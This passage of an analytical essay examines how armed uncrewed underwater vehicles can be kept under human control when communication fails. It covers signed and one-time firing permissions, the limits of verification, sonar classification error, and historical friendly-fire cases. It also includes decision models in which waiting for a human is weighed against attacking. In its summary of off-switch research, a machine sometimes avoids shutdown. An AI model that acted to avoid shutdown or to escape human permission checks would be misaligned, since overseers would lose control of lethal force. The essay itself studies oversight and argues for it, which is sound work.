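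The hospital ship result follows from how the researchers wrote the two orders, only one of which required human permission. It shows how such a requirement can block a reflexive attack when the software enforces it, but it doesn't show that a vehicle could recognise the deception. All four missions take place at or above the surface, where cameras and radio work, and the pirate mission leaves out jamming. Phoenix and Aries went to sea, but neither had ethical constraints in its software. The report recommends field experiments as a next step.

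From this work, Brutzman and colleagues conclude that humans can control unmanned systems over long distances and periods through well-defined orders and data security. How far that holds for the strait depends on what counts as control. An order that requires live permission reliably prevents attacks the commanders have not approved, but when contact is lost it also stops them from ordering an attack they would have approved. If the order gives permission in advance, the commanders control the rule but have not judged this particular submarine. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that one missed permission message could invalidate everything that follows and amount to a loss of control over lethal force.

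The comparison with human subordinates is also weaker than the report suggests. It likens the relationship between commander and vehicle to mission command, in which officers receive a purpose and use their initiative to achieve it when they cannot communicate. A finite set of branches can be tested because it leaves out most of that initiative. An officer who meets a situation the order did not foresee can consider what the commander would have wanted, whereas the vehicle follows its exception branch.

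### An order for the strait

The order below applies the three-outcome method to the running case and is valid for 14 days inside a charted box that excludes territorial waters. The torpedo starts locked. An officer can release it only by sending a signed permission that names one contact, allows one shot and expires after five minutes. The ten-minute clock starts when the software first classifies the contact as hostile.

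| Step | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the order is in date and the vehicle is inside its box | Go to 2 | Withdraw, weapon locked | Clock or navigation fault: withdraw, weapon locked |
| 2. Test whether the contact is a hostile submarine about to fire | Go to 3 | Record it and resume the patrol | Cannot tell: go to 3 and mark the report "unresolved" |
| 3. Report, and wait up to four minutes for a valid reply | Go to 4 | No reply: go to 5 | Reply fails its security checks: discard it and go to 5 |
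| 4. Check that the reply permits an attack on this contact now | Go to 6 | Follow the reply if it orders something else, otherwise hold | Contact lost or confused with another: go to 5 |
| 5. Warn the friendly ship and keep listening until minute ten | Valid reply: go to 4 | No reply: hold, weapon locked | Transmitter fault: keep listening, then hold |
| 6. Recheck every limit immediately before firing | Fire once and cancel the permission | Lock the weapon and report | Lock the weapon and report |

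In the running case, the vehicle passes steps 1 and 2, gets no answer at step 3, sends its warning at minute four and holds at minute ten. The four-minute limit is a compromise between allowing time for a reply and leaving the ship time to turn and ready its decoys. Over the poor link described earlier, the report alone could take three minutes to get through, so a reply would rarely arrive within four. The vehicle therefore keeps listening in step 5, after it has sent the warning. It can go back and forth between steps 4 and 5 until the ten-minute limit ends the loop. Brutzman and colleagues recommend writing such a stopping condition for every repeated task.

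Changing step 5 from "No reply: hold, weapon locked" to "No reply: fire if the classification still stands" would turn this into an order that delegates authority to kill. The rest of the table could stay almost the same.

### Forged and stale orders

The order above relies on the vehicle recognising a valid reply. Brutzman and colleagues propose that commanders compress, sign and encrypt each message. To create the digital signature, the commander's system combines the message with a private key. The vehicle checks the signature with a matching public key that staff loaded before departure. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. An enemy who captures the vehicle gets only the public key, which cannot produce new signatures.

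Digital signatures take time to send over slow links. A common type is 64 bytes long, which takes about ten seconds on a 50-bit-per-second VLF channel. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, a US standard designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, is 2,420 bytes and would take almost six and a half minutes. A shorter code based on a shared secret would take only a few seconds, but anyone who extracted the secret from a captured vehicle could forge messages to every vehicle that used it.

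A valid signature also doesn't show that an order is current. An enemy could record a genuine permission to fire, block it from reaching the vehicle, and transmit it the next day with its signature still valid. If the permission has an expiry time, the vehicle can reject it, as long as the vehicle's clock is right. A clock that drifts by a second a day would be 14 seconds off at the end of the patrol, which is a small error for a five-minute permission. False GPS signals are a bigger danger, because a vehicle that surfaces and uses them to correct its clock might accept an expired order. The software can refuse any correction larger than the clock's plausible drift.

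One-time permissions prevent an enemy or a faulty relay from making the vehicle act twice on the same message. Each permission has a number that the vehicle accepts only once. One way to build them is to generate a random number for each permission before departure, keep it ashore and load only its hash onto the vehicle. The hash is a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the number. To give permission, the commander sends the number, and the vehicle computes its hash, checks that it matches a stored one and deletes that entry. The number alone does not identify a target, so the commander must also sign the message that ties it to a contact and a time.

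An order has to allow for messages that never arrive. If permission lasts until someone revokes it, an enemy or a bad channel can prolong it by blocking the revocation. An expiry time prevents this by making permission lapse unless someone renews it, but then the same interference leaves the vehicle without permission to use its weapons.

Brutzman and colleagues also suggest recording every order in a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries nobody can secretly alter. They imagine an enemy who captures a vehicle, makes it attack a neutral ship and blames its former owners. A complete ledger could later help investigators show that the owners never gave the order. But a vehicle out of contact cannot compare its ledger with anyone else's, and numbering the messages would be enough to reveal a gap once contact resumed.

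### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case its model allows, whereas testing checks only some cases. For the strait order, a checker could prove that only step 6 releases the torpedo, that every route to step 6 passes through step 4, and that every route ends by a fixed time. If the software matched the model, the vehicle would never fire without a valid permission.

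The proof would assume that the inputs are correct. Step 2 succeeds whenever the classifier outputs "hostile submarine about to fire", whether or not there is one. The proof also wouldn't cover situations the order left out, such as a ceasefire the two governments agreed an hour earlier, or a contact that surfaces and signals distress. The altered version that fires on silence would pass the same check, since that order is just as complete and consistent.

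Published proofs tend to be narrower still. Britain's National Oceanography Centre has an underwater vehicle with a safety program called the Last Response Engine, which sits between the operator's commands and the autopilot. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a proof that a model of this program cannot deadlock, meaning it never reaches a state with no next step. The proof is useful, but a program that never deadlocks can still steer the vehicle into equipment on the seabed, which is the main hazard.

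Language models have begun to do some of this engineering. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies a set of them to the same vehicle. People write the requirements, and the language models generate the remaining design documents and models, with links that let an engineer trace each part back to a requirement. This could make verification cheaper and more common, but it would not supply a requirement that people forgot to write.

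Other projects let a language model plan during the mission and use more predictable software for checks. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) considers a UUV whose rudder is damaged while it is out of contact. A language model on the vehicle proposes a new path, and a conventional solver confirms that the damaged vehicle can physically follow it. In *Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions* (2025), software checks a human's request against a database of what the robot can do, and a language model then turns the request into a sequence of actions. These checks establish whether the vehicle can carry out a plan, not whether it should. For a weapon, the checker would also need the permissions and limits in the mission order.

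Learned components are harder to verify because nobody wrote the rules they follow. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) reviews a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a UUV that follows cables or pipes along the seabed. Its engineers divided the system into parts, verified the learned ones separately and built a formal argument that the whole system was safe. Tracking a submarine would be a much harder test because a submarine moves and its crew may try to deceive the vehicle.

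Guarantees can also reduce performance. Vishwakarma and colleagues discuss controllers that keep a vehicle within a set of states from which it can always remain safe, and note that these may make it less agile in confined spaces. On long missions, small errors in a vehicle's estimates can build up and spread into its planning and steering, according to *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026). This could cause Step 1 of the strait order to fail, because a vehicle that has drifted several kilometres may still calculate that it is inside its box. Limiting the permitted position error helps only if the vehicle estimates that error accurately.

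### When the mother ship sinks

Some UUVs depend on a nearby ship for orders, message relay and recovery, so they could lose all three if that ship sinks. The problem is becoming more pressing for surface vessels too. In October 2026 the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel, a first for the US Navy. The Navy has not identified the vessel or its payload, although its acting secretary, Hung Cao, spoke of having "more guns out there". In Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, Alix Valenti asks what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost.

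If the mother ship survives long enough, it can hand over control. For the lifeboat mission, Brutzman considers transferring supervision to another vessel partway through and says this "appears feasible", but reports no test. Impossible Metals, which develops robots for seabed mining, has a plan for when bad weather or a fire makes the ship unavailable. Someone sends the robot an acoustic message to change course or hold its position, in extreme cases until a second ship takes over. A torpedo hit may leave no time to send that message.

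The mission order has to name successors before departure in case the command ship is lost suddenly, and the vehicle has to carry their keys. The vehicle also needs a rule for when a successor takes over, which is difficult because it can't distinguish a sunken ship from a jammed one at a distance. If a second ship took charge while the first was still afloat, the vehicle might receive contradictory orders. One solution is to let any listed ship cancel an attack but allow only one at a time to permit it. A mistaken handover would then be more likely to prevent an attack than to cause one.

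A group of vehicles can redistribute some of its work without human direction. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models teams of UUVs that lose members while searching an area. When the remaining vehicles could exchange information, they rearranged the search and covered considerably more ground than when they could not. They communicated only at short range, to reduce the risk of detection. Redistributing a search raises few objections. Letting vehicles inherit permission to fire would raise more serious ones, because they would be passing among themselves an authority that a human gave to a particular officer.

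The ship under threat in the strait could be the vehicle's own mother ship. Its sinking would be strong evidence that the software had classified the submarine correctly, but it might also kill the officer who could permit a shot. The torpedo would then stay locked for the rest of the patrol unless the mission order named a successor.

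## Can a vehicle alone tell a real threat from a false one?

Step 2 of the strait order tests whether the contact is a hostile submarine about to fire, which requires four judgments. The software has to detect that something is there, classify it as a submarine rather than a whale or a trawler, identify whose submarine it is, and infer what its captain intends. All four judgments must be right. If the software got each one right nine times in ten, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only about two times in three.

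### What sonar can measure

A UUV can listen with passive sonar without giving itself away. Engines, pumps and propellers produce steady tones, which appear as lines when software splits the sound into its frequencies. For example, a five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces one line at 2 Hz from its rotation and another at 10 Hz from the passing blades. Tyagi (2026) notes in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* that such lines can reveal a vessel's speed and its number of propeller shafts. But the lines shift as the vessel approaches or recedes, and picking them out of background noise can take time. A diesel-electric submarine moving slowly on its batteries may be too quiet for passive sonar to detect.

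Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. An echo that returns after 6.7 seconds comes from something about five kilometres away, and a change in its pitch shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Active sonar works even on a silent submarine, but rocks, wrecks and whales return echoes too, and the pulse reveals the vehicle to anyone listening nearby.

| Judgment | Evidence from passive sonar | Evidence from active sonar |
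|---|---|---|
| Detect: is anything there? | Noise that stands out from the background | An echo, even from a silent object |
| Classify: what kind of thing is it? | Tones from shafts, propellers and pumps | Rough size and speed |
| Identify: whose is it? | A match with a stored recording, if one exists | Very little |
| Infer intent: what will it do? | Sounds of preparation, such as a torpedo tube flooding | Changes of course and range |

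Intent is the hardest of the four because the same sounds and movements fit several plans. A captain who floods a torpedo tube and turns towards the ship may be about to fire, rehearsing an attack, preparing in case the ship attacks first, or still undecided. Developers also have few examples to train software on. They can record thousands of cargo ships, but submarines have very rarely attacked ships since 1945, so nobody can collect many recordings of the minutes before an attack.

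### How well software recognises ships

Most public research concerns the second judgment, classification, and nearly all of it uses recordings of surface ships. Researchers can label these recordings by checking which ship was passing, because surface ships, unlike submerged submarines, broadcast their identity and position by radio. Navies have secret recordings of submarines, and their classifiers may do better than the published ones, but outsiders cannot check this.

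Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 vessels for *UniqueShip*, a DARPA-funded project. The recordings came from two hydrophones about 100 metres down in the Strait of Georgia, on Canada's Pacific coast. In the main test, models sorted five-second clips into cargo ships, tankers, tugs, passenger ships and background noise. The best model was right 66.5% of the time on vessels absent from the training data, against 20% for guessing. It often confused tankers with cargo ships but recognised background noise fairly easily, which suggests that detecting a vessel was easier than identifying its type.

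Those conditions were favourable because every ship was within two kilometres of the hydrophone, and the researchers left out recordings with two or more vessels in that range. A vehicle guarding a strait would have to classify distant contacts through the noise of other traffic. It would also have less computing power than a laboratory, and Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that this limits the algorithms it can run. In the *UniqueShip* tests, the smallest model scored 61.7%.

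Many published scores are much higher, partly because of how researchers divide their data. They commonly cut recordings into short clips and assign them to training and test sets at random. Clips from one ship, even from a single pass, then end up in both sets, a problem engineers call data leakage. A model can score well by memorising a particular tanker, or the background noise on that day, without learning what tankers in general sound like. Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by training the same type of model twice on each of three datasets, once with ships shared between the two sets and once without.

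| Dataset | Accuracy with shared ships | Accuracy on new ships |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip, four classes | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD, five classes | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip, five classes | 82.6% | 66.5% |

The drop was largest for VTUAD, which has only 93 vessels in the version they used, five of them tankers. To prevent leakage, they recommend keeping all clips of a vessel in the same set, grouping background recordings by day, and publishing the split so others can use it. The data can also be divided by date. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) describes a model trained on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and tested on later ones. Almost 60% of the test clips came from ships that were not in the training data, and a vehicle on patrol would also encounter such ships.

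More data improves accuracy slowly. Doubling the number of vessels raised accuracy on *UniqueShip* by about 2.5 percentage points, and doubling the hours of audio raised it by about one point. At that rate, going from 66.5% to 95% would take roughly eleven more doublings of the number of vessels, to several million, which is many times the world's merchant fleet. Better models could reduce the number needed, but recording more ships alone is unlikely to be enough.

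Some ships are also consistently hard to classify. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first would classify a clip correctly. It was right about 77% of the time using little more than the vessel's identity, compared with 62% for always answering "yes". In the strait, the software could analyse 120 five-second clips in ten minutes and make the same mistake on most of them, so a long run of matching results would be weaker evidence than it looked.

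Identifying an individual vessel is harder still. Tyagi notes that models now classify ship types with accuracies around 95% on ShipsEar, a popular small dataset, but under tests that allow leakage between training and test data. Tyagi's stricter test, on a different dataset, required a model to match a recording of a vessel's passage to another passage by the same vessel, among 98 candidates from 40 vessels. The model's top match was correct 25% of the time, against 26% for a conventional method that compares tones and 35% for the two combined. Duplicate recordings of the same passage had inflated the scores by 16 to 21 percentage points before Tyagi removed them. Tyagi concludes that the system could help an analyst narrow down a list, but should not identify vessels by itself.

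Identifying vessels is also harder in new waters. When Tyagi trained the model further on recordings from a second hydrophone network, it improved on the vessels in those recordings but not on others. Agashe, Van Dine and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Neural Edge Histogram Descriptors for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* that models trained on one collection of sounds may do worse on another. A navy could collect recordings in the strait before a crisis, but it would still have to expect submarines it had never recorded.

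Partly for this reason, navies also identify submarines by where they are. During the Falklands War of 1982, the British task group's commander, Admiral Woodward, wanted his submarines to roam freely but never attack a submerged contact, in case it was British. Headquarters instead gave each submarine its own area (Harper, 1994, *Submarine Operations During the Falklands War*). A vehicle could carry a chart of its own area and treat any submarine it detected there as foreign. That would work without a link to shore, but it would not distinguish a hostile submarine from a neutral one, and it would fail if a friendly submarine strayed into the area.

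An officer who receives the vehicle's summary without the recording has little evidence to check. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) criticises conventional classifiers for giving a category and a confidence score without showing which sounds support the decision or how the water may have altered them. A confidence score of 95% could come from clear propeller tones or from a quirk of the background noise.

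### Decoys and deceptive sounds

Navies have long used decoys that imitate the noise or echo of a real vessel. In May 1982 the Argentine submarine *San Luis* fired at the British ships HMS *Arrow* and HMS *Alacrity*. When *Arrow*'s crew hauled in their towed decoy, they found it damaged, apparently by the torpedo. An adversary could use decoys the same way against an armed UUV, either to make it waste a torpedo or to divert it from a real submarine.

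Machine learning adds another weakness, because someone who understands a classifier may be able to alter a sound just enough to change its label without making it seem strange to a human listener. According to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), defences that work on land often fail underwater. One is to train the classifier on examples of attacks, but realistic examples are hard to produce for underwater sound. Another is to reject inputs with unusual statistics, but the statistics of normal underwater sound keep changing. Even without an attacker, software may mistake the clicks of whales and dolphins for machinery, and sharp changes in water temperature bend sound so that a contact seems to be somewhere it is not.

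A decoy rarely copies everything about a submarine. A small device that plays engine noise may return too weak an echo, or move in a way no submarine could. A vehicle can therefore expose a decoy by checking one kind of evidence against another, unless the adversary has prepared for both checks.

### One attacker in a thousand contacts

An alarm can be very accurate and still usually be wrong, if real attackers are rare. Suppose a vehicle's software raises an alarm for 95% of real attackers and for only 1% of other contacts, and that one contact in 1,000 is a real attacker. These figures are invented, and the error rates are much better than the published results on ships would suggest. In 100,000 contacts there would be 100 attackers, and the software would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. Bayes' theorem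 gives the same answer:

P(attacker | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

The result depends heavily on the share of contacts that are attackers, which statisticians call the base rate. If it were one in 50, the same alarm would be right about two times in three. A crisis probably raises the base rate, but nobody could measure it for a strait where no attack has yet happened. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If it were 5% instead of 1%, and one contact in 1,000 were an attacker, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. A navy relying on such an alarm would hardly meet its legal duty to verify its targets.

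A single false-alarm rate also does not account for intent. A whale might rarely trigger the alarm, but a hostile submarine that is only watching has the same engines and propeller as one that is about to fire. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile submarines, and one of those 20 is about to attack. If software identified all 20 but could not tell which one meant to fire, only 5% of its attack warnings would be correct. More surveillance also brings more hostile submarines into the strait, so tension could increase both false and real alarms.

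A second sensor can help a lot. In the table below, each sensor has the same error rates as before, and the software raises an alarm only when both indicate an attacker. Each row covers 100,000 contacts, including 100 attackers. The lower rows assume that some causes of false alarms, such as a good decoy, always fool both sensors.

| Arrangement | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
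|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 90 | 108 | 46% |
| Two sensors that share half of their false alarms | 90 | 502 | 15% |
| Two sensors that share all of their false alarms | 90 | 999 | 8% |

Even a small overlap in what fools two sensors removes much of the benefit of using both. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that fools both sensors, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 90% to 46%. Two hydrophones that pick up the same recorded engine noise will agree for the wrong reason, and so will two classifiers trained on the same recordings. A magnetic sensor that responds to a steel hull is a better check on passive sonar, because a small loudspeaker would not trigger it, though it works only at short range. It is a poorer check on active sonar when the contact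 might be a wreck, because a wreck contains steel and also returns an echo.

Requiring two alarms also means missing ten in every hundred real attackers instead of five. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed attacker is compared with a false alarm.

### Mistakes by crews and their machines

The Falklands War is one of the few modern cases in which a navy hunted a submarine that was trying to attack it. *Shallow Waters, Big Lessons* (Palombella, 2025), an account by a retired Italian admiral, describes British crews firing at sonar and radar signals from whales, wrecks and flocks of seagulls, and blames the shallow, noisy water for these false contacts. *During the Falklands war, the British Navy mistook whales for submarines* summarises crew diaries from the frigate HMS *Brilliant*, which record that two torpedoes each hit a whale and that one of the ship's helicopters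 attacked a third. On 1 May, while British forces dropped dozens of depth charges, the Argentine submarine *San Luis* lay on the seabed about 70 metres down.

The Argentine crew also had trouble telling real targets from false ones. On 8 May they fired at what they took for a submarine, and 12 minutes later they heard an explosion from the right direction. Britain reported no loss, and Harper suggests the torpedo may have hit the seabed. A UUV in the same position might have logged a successful attack.

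The British crews had these false alarms even though they were experienced and their surface ships could radio their commanders. But the crews were at war, had already come under attack, and had good reason to waste a torpedo rather than risk a ship. Their record shows how often sonar contacts mislead people who are prepared to shoot at doubtful ones. Crews ordered to be sure before firing, as they presumably would be in the strait before any fighting, would make fewer errors.

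On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when they mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the Navy's investigation concluded that the crew had misread data from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapon-control system. They believed the aircraft was descending at a fighter's speed, but it was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The captain was in radio contact with the regional commander, who agreed to his plan to fire on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft.

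People still disagree about how much to blame the machine. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that investigators faulted the sailors. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to this accident and the later Patriot ones. Both accounts can be right if the display made a common human error more likely. Software reading the altitude directly might have avoided that mistake, which is a real argument for automation, but it would still have had to judge why the aircraft was approaching.

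The burden of proof also mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet*. Under pressure, the captain was looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless. The strait order reverses that burden by requiring a vehicle that cannot classify a contact to keep its weapon locked unless a human permits a shot.

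During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, which a battery mistook for a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributing factors. The software's criteria for identifying such missiles were so broad that the descending aircraft met them. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power without warning the crew. The operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

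That battery had only partial contact with its headquarters. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the operators relied on a radio link through a neighbouring battery. British investigators thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the operators recognise the Tornado as friendly. Of these cases, this one is the best evidence that isolation itself can contribute to a mistaken attack.

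The campaign was also a real example of the base-rate problem. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights over 30 days. It estimated that the 60 Patriot batteries could have had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The Patriots therefore made very few errors per observation, but two of the eleven targets that the board describes them firing at were friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, and noted that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks rather than the conditions in Iraq.

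The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, whose pilot died on 2 April. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, one battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Each report made operators at the other sites more confident. Working communications spread the error by making related mistakes look like independent confirmation.

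Human review over a working link to the vehicle in the strait could fail in the same way. Review would help most if the officer had evidence that the vehicle lacked, such as the positions of friendly submarines or a recent report from an aircraft. An officer who received only the software's label and confidence score could approve the shot without adding any independent check.

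## When is waiting better than acting?

In the example of two independent sensors, an alarm was right 90% of the time. Whether that is accurate enough to justify firing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and what the vehicle could gain by waiting. A simple model can combine these factors and show which assumptions matter most.

### Attack or hold

Suppose no reply can come, so the vehicle in the strait must either attack or hold. Let p be the chance that the contact really is a hostile submarine about to fire. A correct attack averts a harm B, and a mistaken one does a harm C. If holding counts as zero, the expected value of attacking, meaning its average result over many such cases, is

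pB − (1 − p)C

Attacking therefore beats holding when

p > C / (B + C)

If C is ten times B, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The alarm from two independent sensors falls just short of it.

Doctors face a similar choice when a diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula with a different letter. Its threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. In this model, patients can also give extra weight to the harms of treatment, which raises the threshold. A navy could likewise give extra weight to killing by mistake.

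The threshold depends heavily on the ratio of C to B. The ship carries 300 people and the submarine perhaps fifty. If we count only those lives, C is a sixth of B, and the vehicle should attack whenever p exceeds 0.14. The ratio reaches ten only if a mistaken attack could do far more harm. For instance, a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting a war that killed 300,000 people would add 3,000 expected deaths to the fifty on the submarine. Those figures are invented, and a full count would also include the risk of war after a correct attack or after the loss of the ship.

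### Waiting for an answer

Now suppose the vehicle can ask for orders. Let q be the chance that it reaches a commander and gets a reply, and d the chance that a real attacker fires before the reply can help. Assume that the commander always judges correctly and that the vehicle holds fire if no answer comes. Waiting then gains something only if the threat is real, the reply arrives and the submarine has not yet fired, so it is worth

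q(1 − d)pB

Attacking at once beats waiting when

p > C / (C + B[1 − q(1 − d)])

With q = 0.6, d = 0.3 and C still ten times B, the threshold rises to about 0.945. At p = 0.95, attacking is worth 0.45B and waiting is worth 0.40B. At p = 0.90, attacking is worth −0.10B and waiting is worth 0.38B. When p is between 0.91 and 0.945, attacking is better than doing nothing but worse than asking first.

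| C compared with B | Threshold if no reply is possible | Threshold if the vehicle can wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Ten times | 0.91 | 0.945 |
| A hundred times | 0.990 | 0.994 |

If jamming is total, q is zero and the threshold falls back to 0.91. It goes no lower because losing contact removes a reason to wait but doesn't make an attack more likely to hit the right target.

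Asking can also do harm, because a transmission can reveal the vehicle. Horvitz works through the same problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for an email assistant that may interrupt its user with a question. The assistant should do nothing when p is low, ask when p is in the middle, and act when p is high. If the harm from transmitting is 0.05B, the vehicle should do nothing when p is below about 0.12, ask when p is between 0.12 and 0.94, and attack when p is higher.

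Suppose surfacing raises q from 0.6 to 0.8 but also raises d, which now includes the chance of losing the contact, from 0.3 to 0.5. The chance of a useful reply then falls from 42% to 40%, even before counting the risk that an enemy finds the vehicle on the surface.

The calculation so far assumes that the vehicle holds fire if no reply comes. If it instead waited until the last useful moment and then fired, the expected value would be p(1 − d)B − (1 − p)(1 − q)C. At p = 0.90 this is 0.23B, which is worse than holding fire without a reply. At p = 0.95 it is about 0.47B, slightly better than either attacking at once or holding fire without a reply. On these figures, firing when no reply comes, as in the altered step 5 of the strait order, would be the best of the three policies for p between about 0.935 and 0.952. A rule of always holding fire without a reply therefore needs support from outside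 this model, such as a milder option or a reason to distrust p.

### Commanders who are wrong, busy or absent

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, shut itself down or let a human decide. The robot does best to leave its off switch working if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational. In the strait, waiting is likewise never worse than attacking or holding if the commander is infallible and replies instantly. Waiting is then worth pB, because the commander allows every correct attack and stops every mistaken one.

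Real commanders make mistakes, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the problem to humans who may not act rationally. Suppose the officer approves 95% of attacks on real attackers and 5% of attacks on other contacts. At p = 0.90, waiting is still worth 0.33B. But if the officer approves whatever the software recommends, waiting is worth −0.22B. This is worse than attacking at once because the review catches no mistakes and the delay lets some real attackers fire first.

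Whether waiting is better than acting also depends on what the human and the machine each know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine has information the human lacks, and under the best policy it sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Adding a limited channel between them never makes the best joint result worse, but it can make the machine defer less. The acoustic link in the strait is such a channel, since it can carry only a short summary.

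Newer research on "learning to defer" trains software to pass difficult cases to people. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) predict from an expert's recent successes and failures when fatigue or bias will make them less reliable. They tested the method on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also covers experts who are sometimes unavailable, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers reviewers with limited capacity, so the downside of asking depends on how busy they are. A headquarters that receives reports from several vehicles at once could realistically face these problems. However, such software learns from feedback on many earlier cases, and no navy has a long record of officers judging whether a submarine was about to attack.

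Irreversible mistakes make learning harder still. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let a machine ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the machine's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it needs to ask both shrink towards zero. But in their setup the mentor always answers before the machine has to act, so the guarantee does not cover a vehicle whose request goes unanswered.

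*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) addresses the problem of people who answer late or not at all. Members of a research group used software assistants that could reschedule meetings. At first, an assistant that needed a decision from its user waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting.

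Their later model compares strategies by how good each party's decisions are, how likely a reply is over time, how much harm waiting does and how much harm comes from gaining more time. No strategy is best in every situation. A machine should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having a human decide instead. In the strait, the harm from waiting rises steeply as the ten minutes run out, but a human decision may also be much better than the machine's if the officer can check the contact against other evidence.

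Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, apply similar reasoning to a drone on course to meet another aircraft, with a radio link delayed by up to ten seconds. Their software calculates how long the drone can safely wait for its pilot before steering clear on its own. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the drone used about 16% more pilot commands than with its onboard system alone, and no near mid-air collisions occurred. The drone can turn, climb or descend to avoid the other aircraft without hurting anyone, but an armed UUV has no fallback that reliably saves the ship without endangering the submarine's crew.

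### Taking another look

While it waits, the vehicle can keep listening, but more information helps only if it could change the decision. Suppose a new sensor, whose errors are independent of the earlier ones, flags 90% of real attackers and 10% of other contacts. At p = 0.90, with no chance of a reply, the vehicle would hold. Taking a reading first and attacking only if the new sensor also flagged the contact would raise its expected result from zero to 0.71B. At p = 0.10, the reading wouldn't help, because even another alarm would raise p only to 0.50, which is still too low to justify an attack.

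*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses this reasoning to set two thresholds for a medical test. Doctors should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing when it is above the upper one, and test when it is in between. For the sensor described here, the thresholds are about 0.53 and 0.99. If taking the reading gave a real attacker a 10% chance of firing first, the thresholds would move to about 0.55 and 0.98.

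When data keeps arriving, the vehicle also has to choose when to stop collecting it, a problem mathematicians call optimal stopping. If the deadline is known and acting early brings no advantage, the vehicle may have no reason to decide early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) analyses a statistical test with a fixed deadline and normally distributed data, and shows that the version most likely to give a positive result by the deadline never gives one before it.

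The vehicle's deadline is the last moment when a shot could still help. A torpedo running at 28 knots takes almost six minutes to cover five kilometres. If the submarine is that far away and will fire at minute ten, the vehicle must launch by about minute four. Permission that arrives at minute nine would be too late to stop the submarine's first shot, although the sound of an approaching torpedo might still make the captain break off the attack.

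The deadline in the strait is only an estimate. In *Grab It Before It's Gone*, Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025) study uncertain deadlines using the example of a company interviewing a job candidate, who may be good or bad and may accept another offer at any time. The company does best to hire once the evidence that the candidate is good crosses a threshold, which can change over time. It gains nothing by rejecting the candidate early, because it loses nothing by continuing to watch. In the strait, attacking corresponds to hiring, so the vehicle has no reason to dismiss a doubtful contact early unless watching it has another drawback, such as draining the battery or leaving another part of the strait unguarded.

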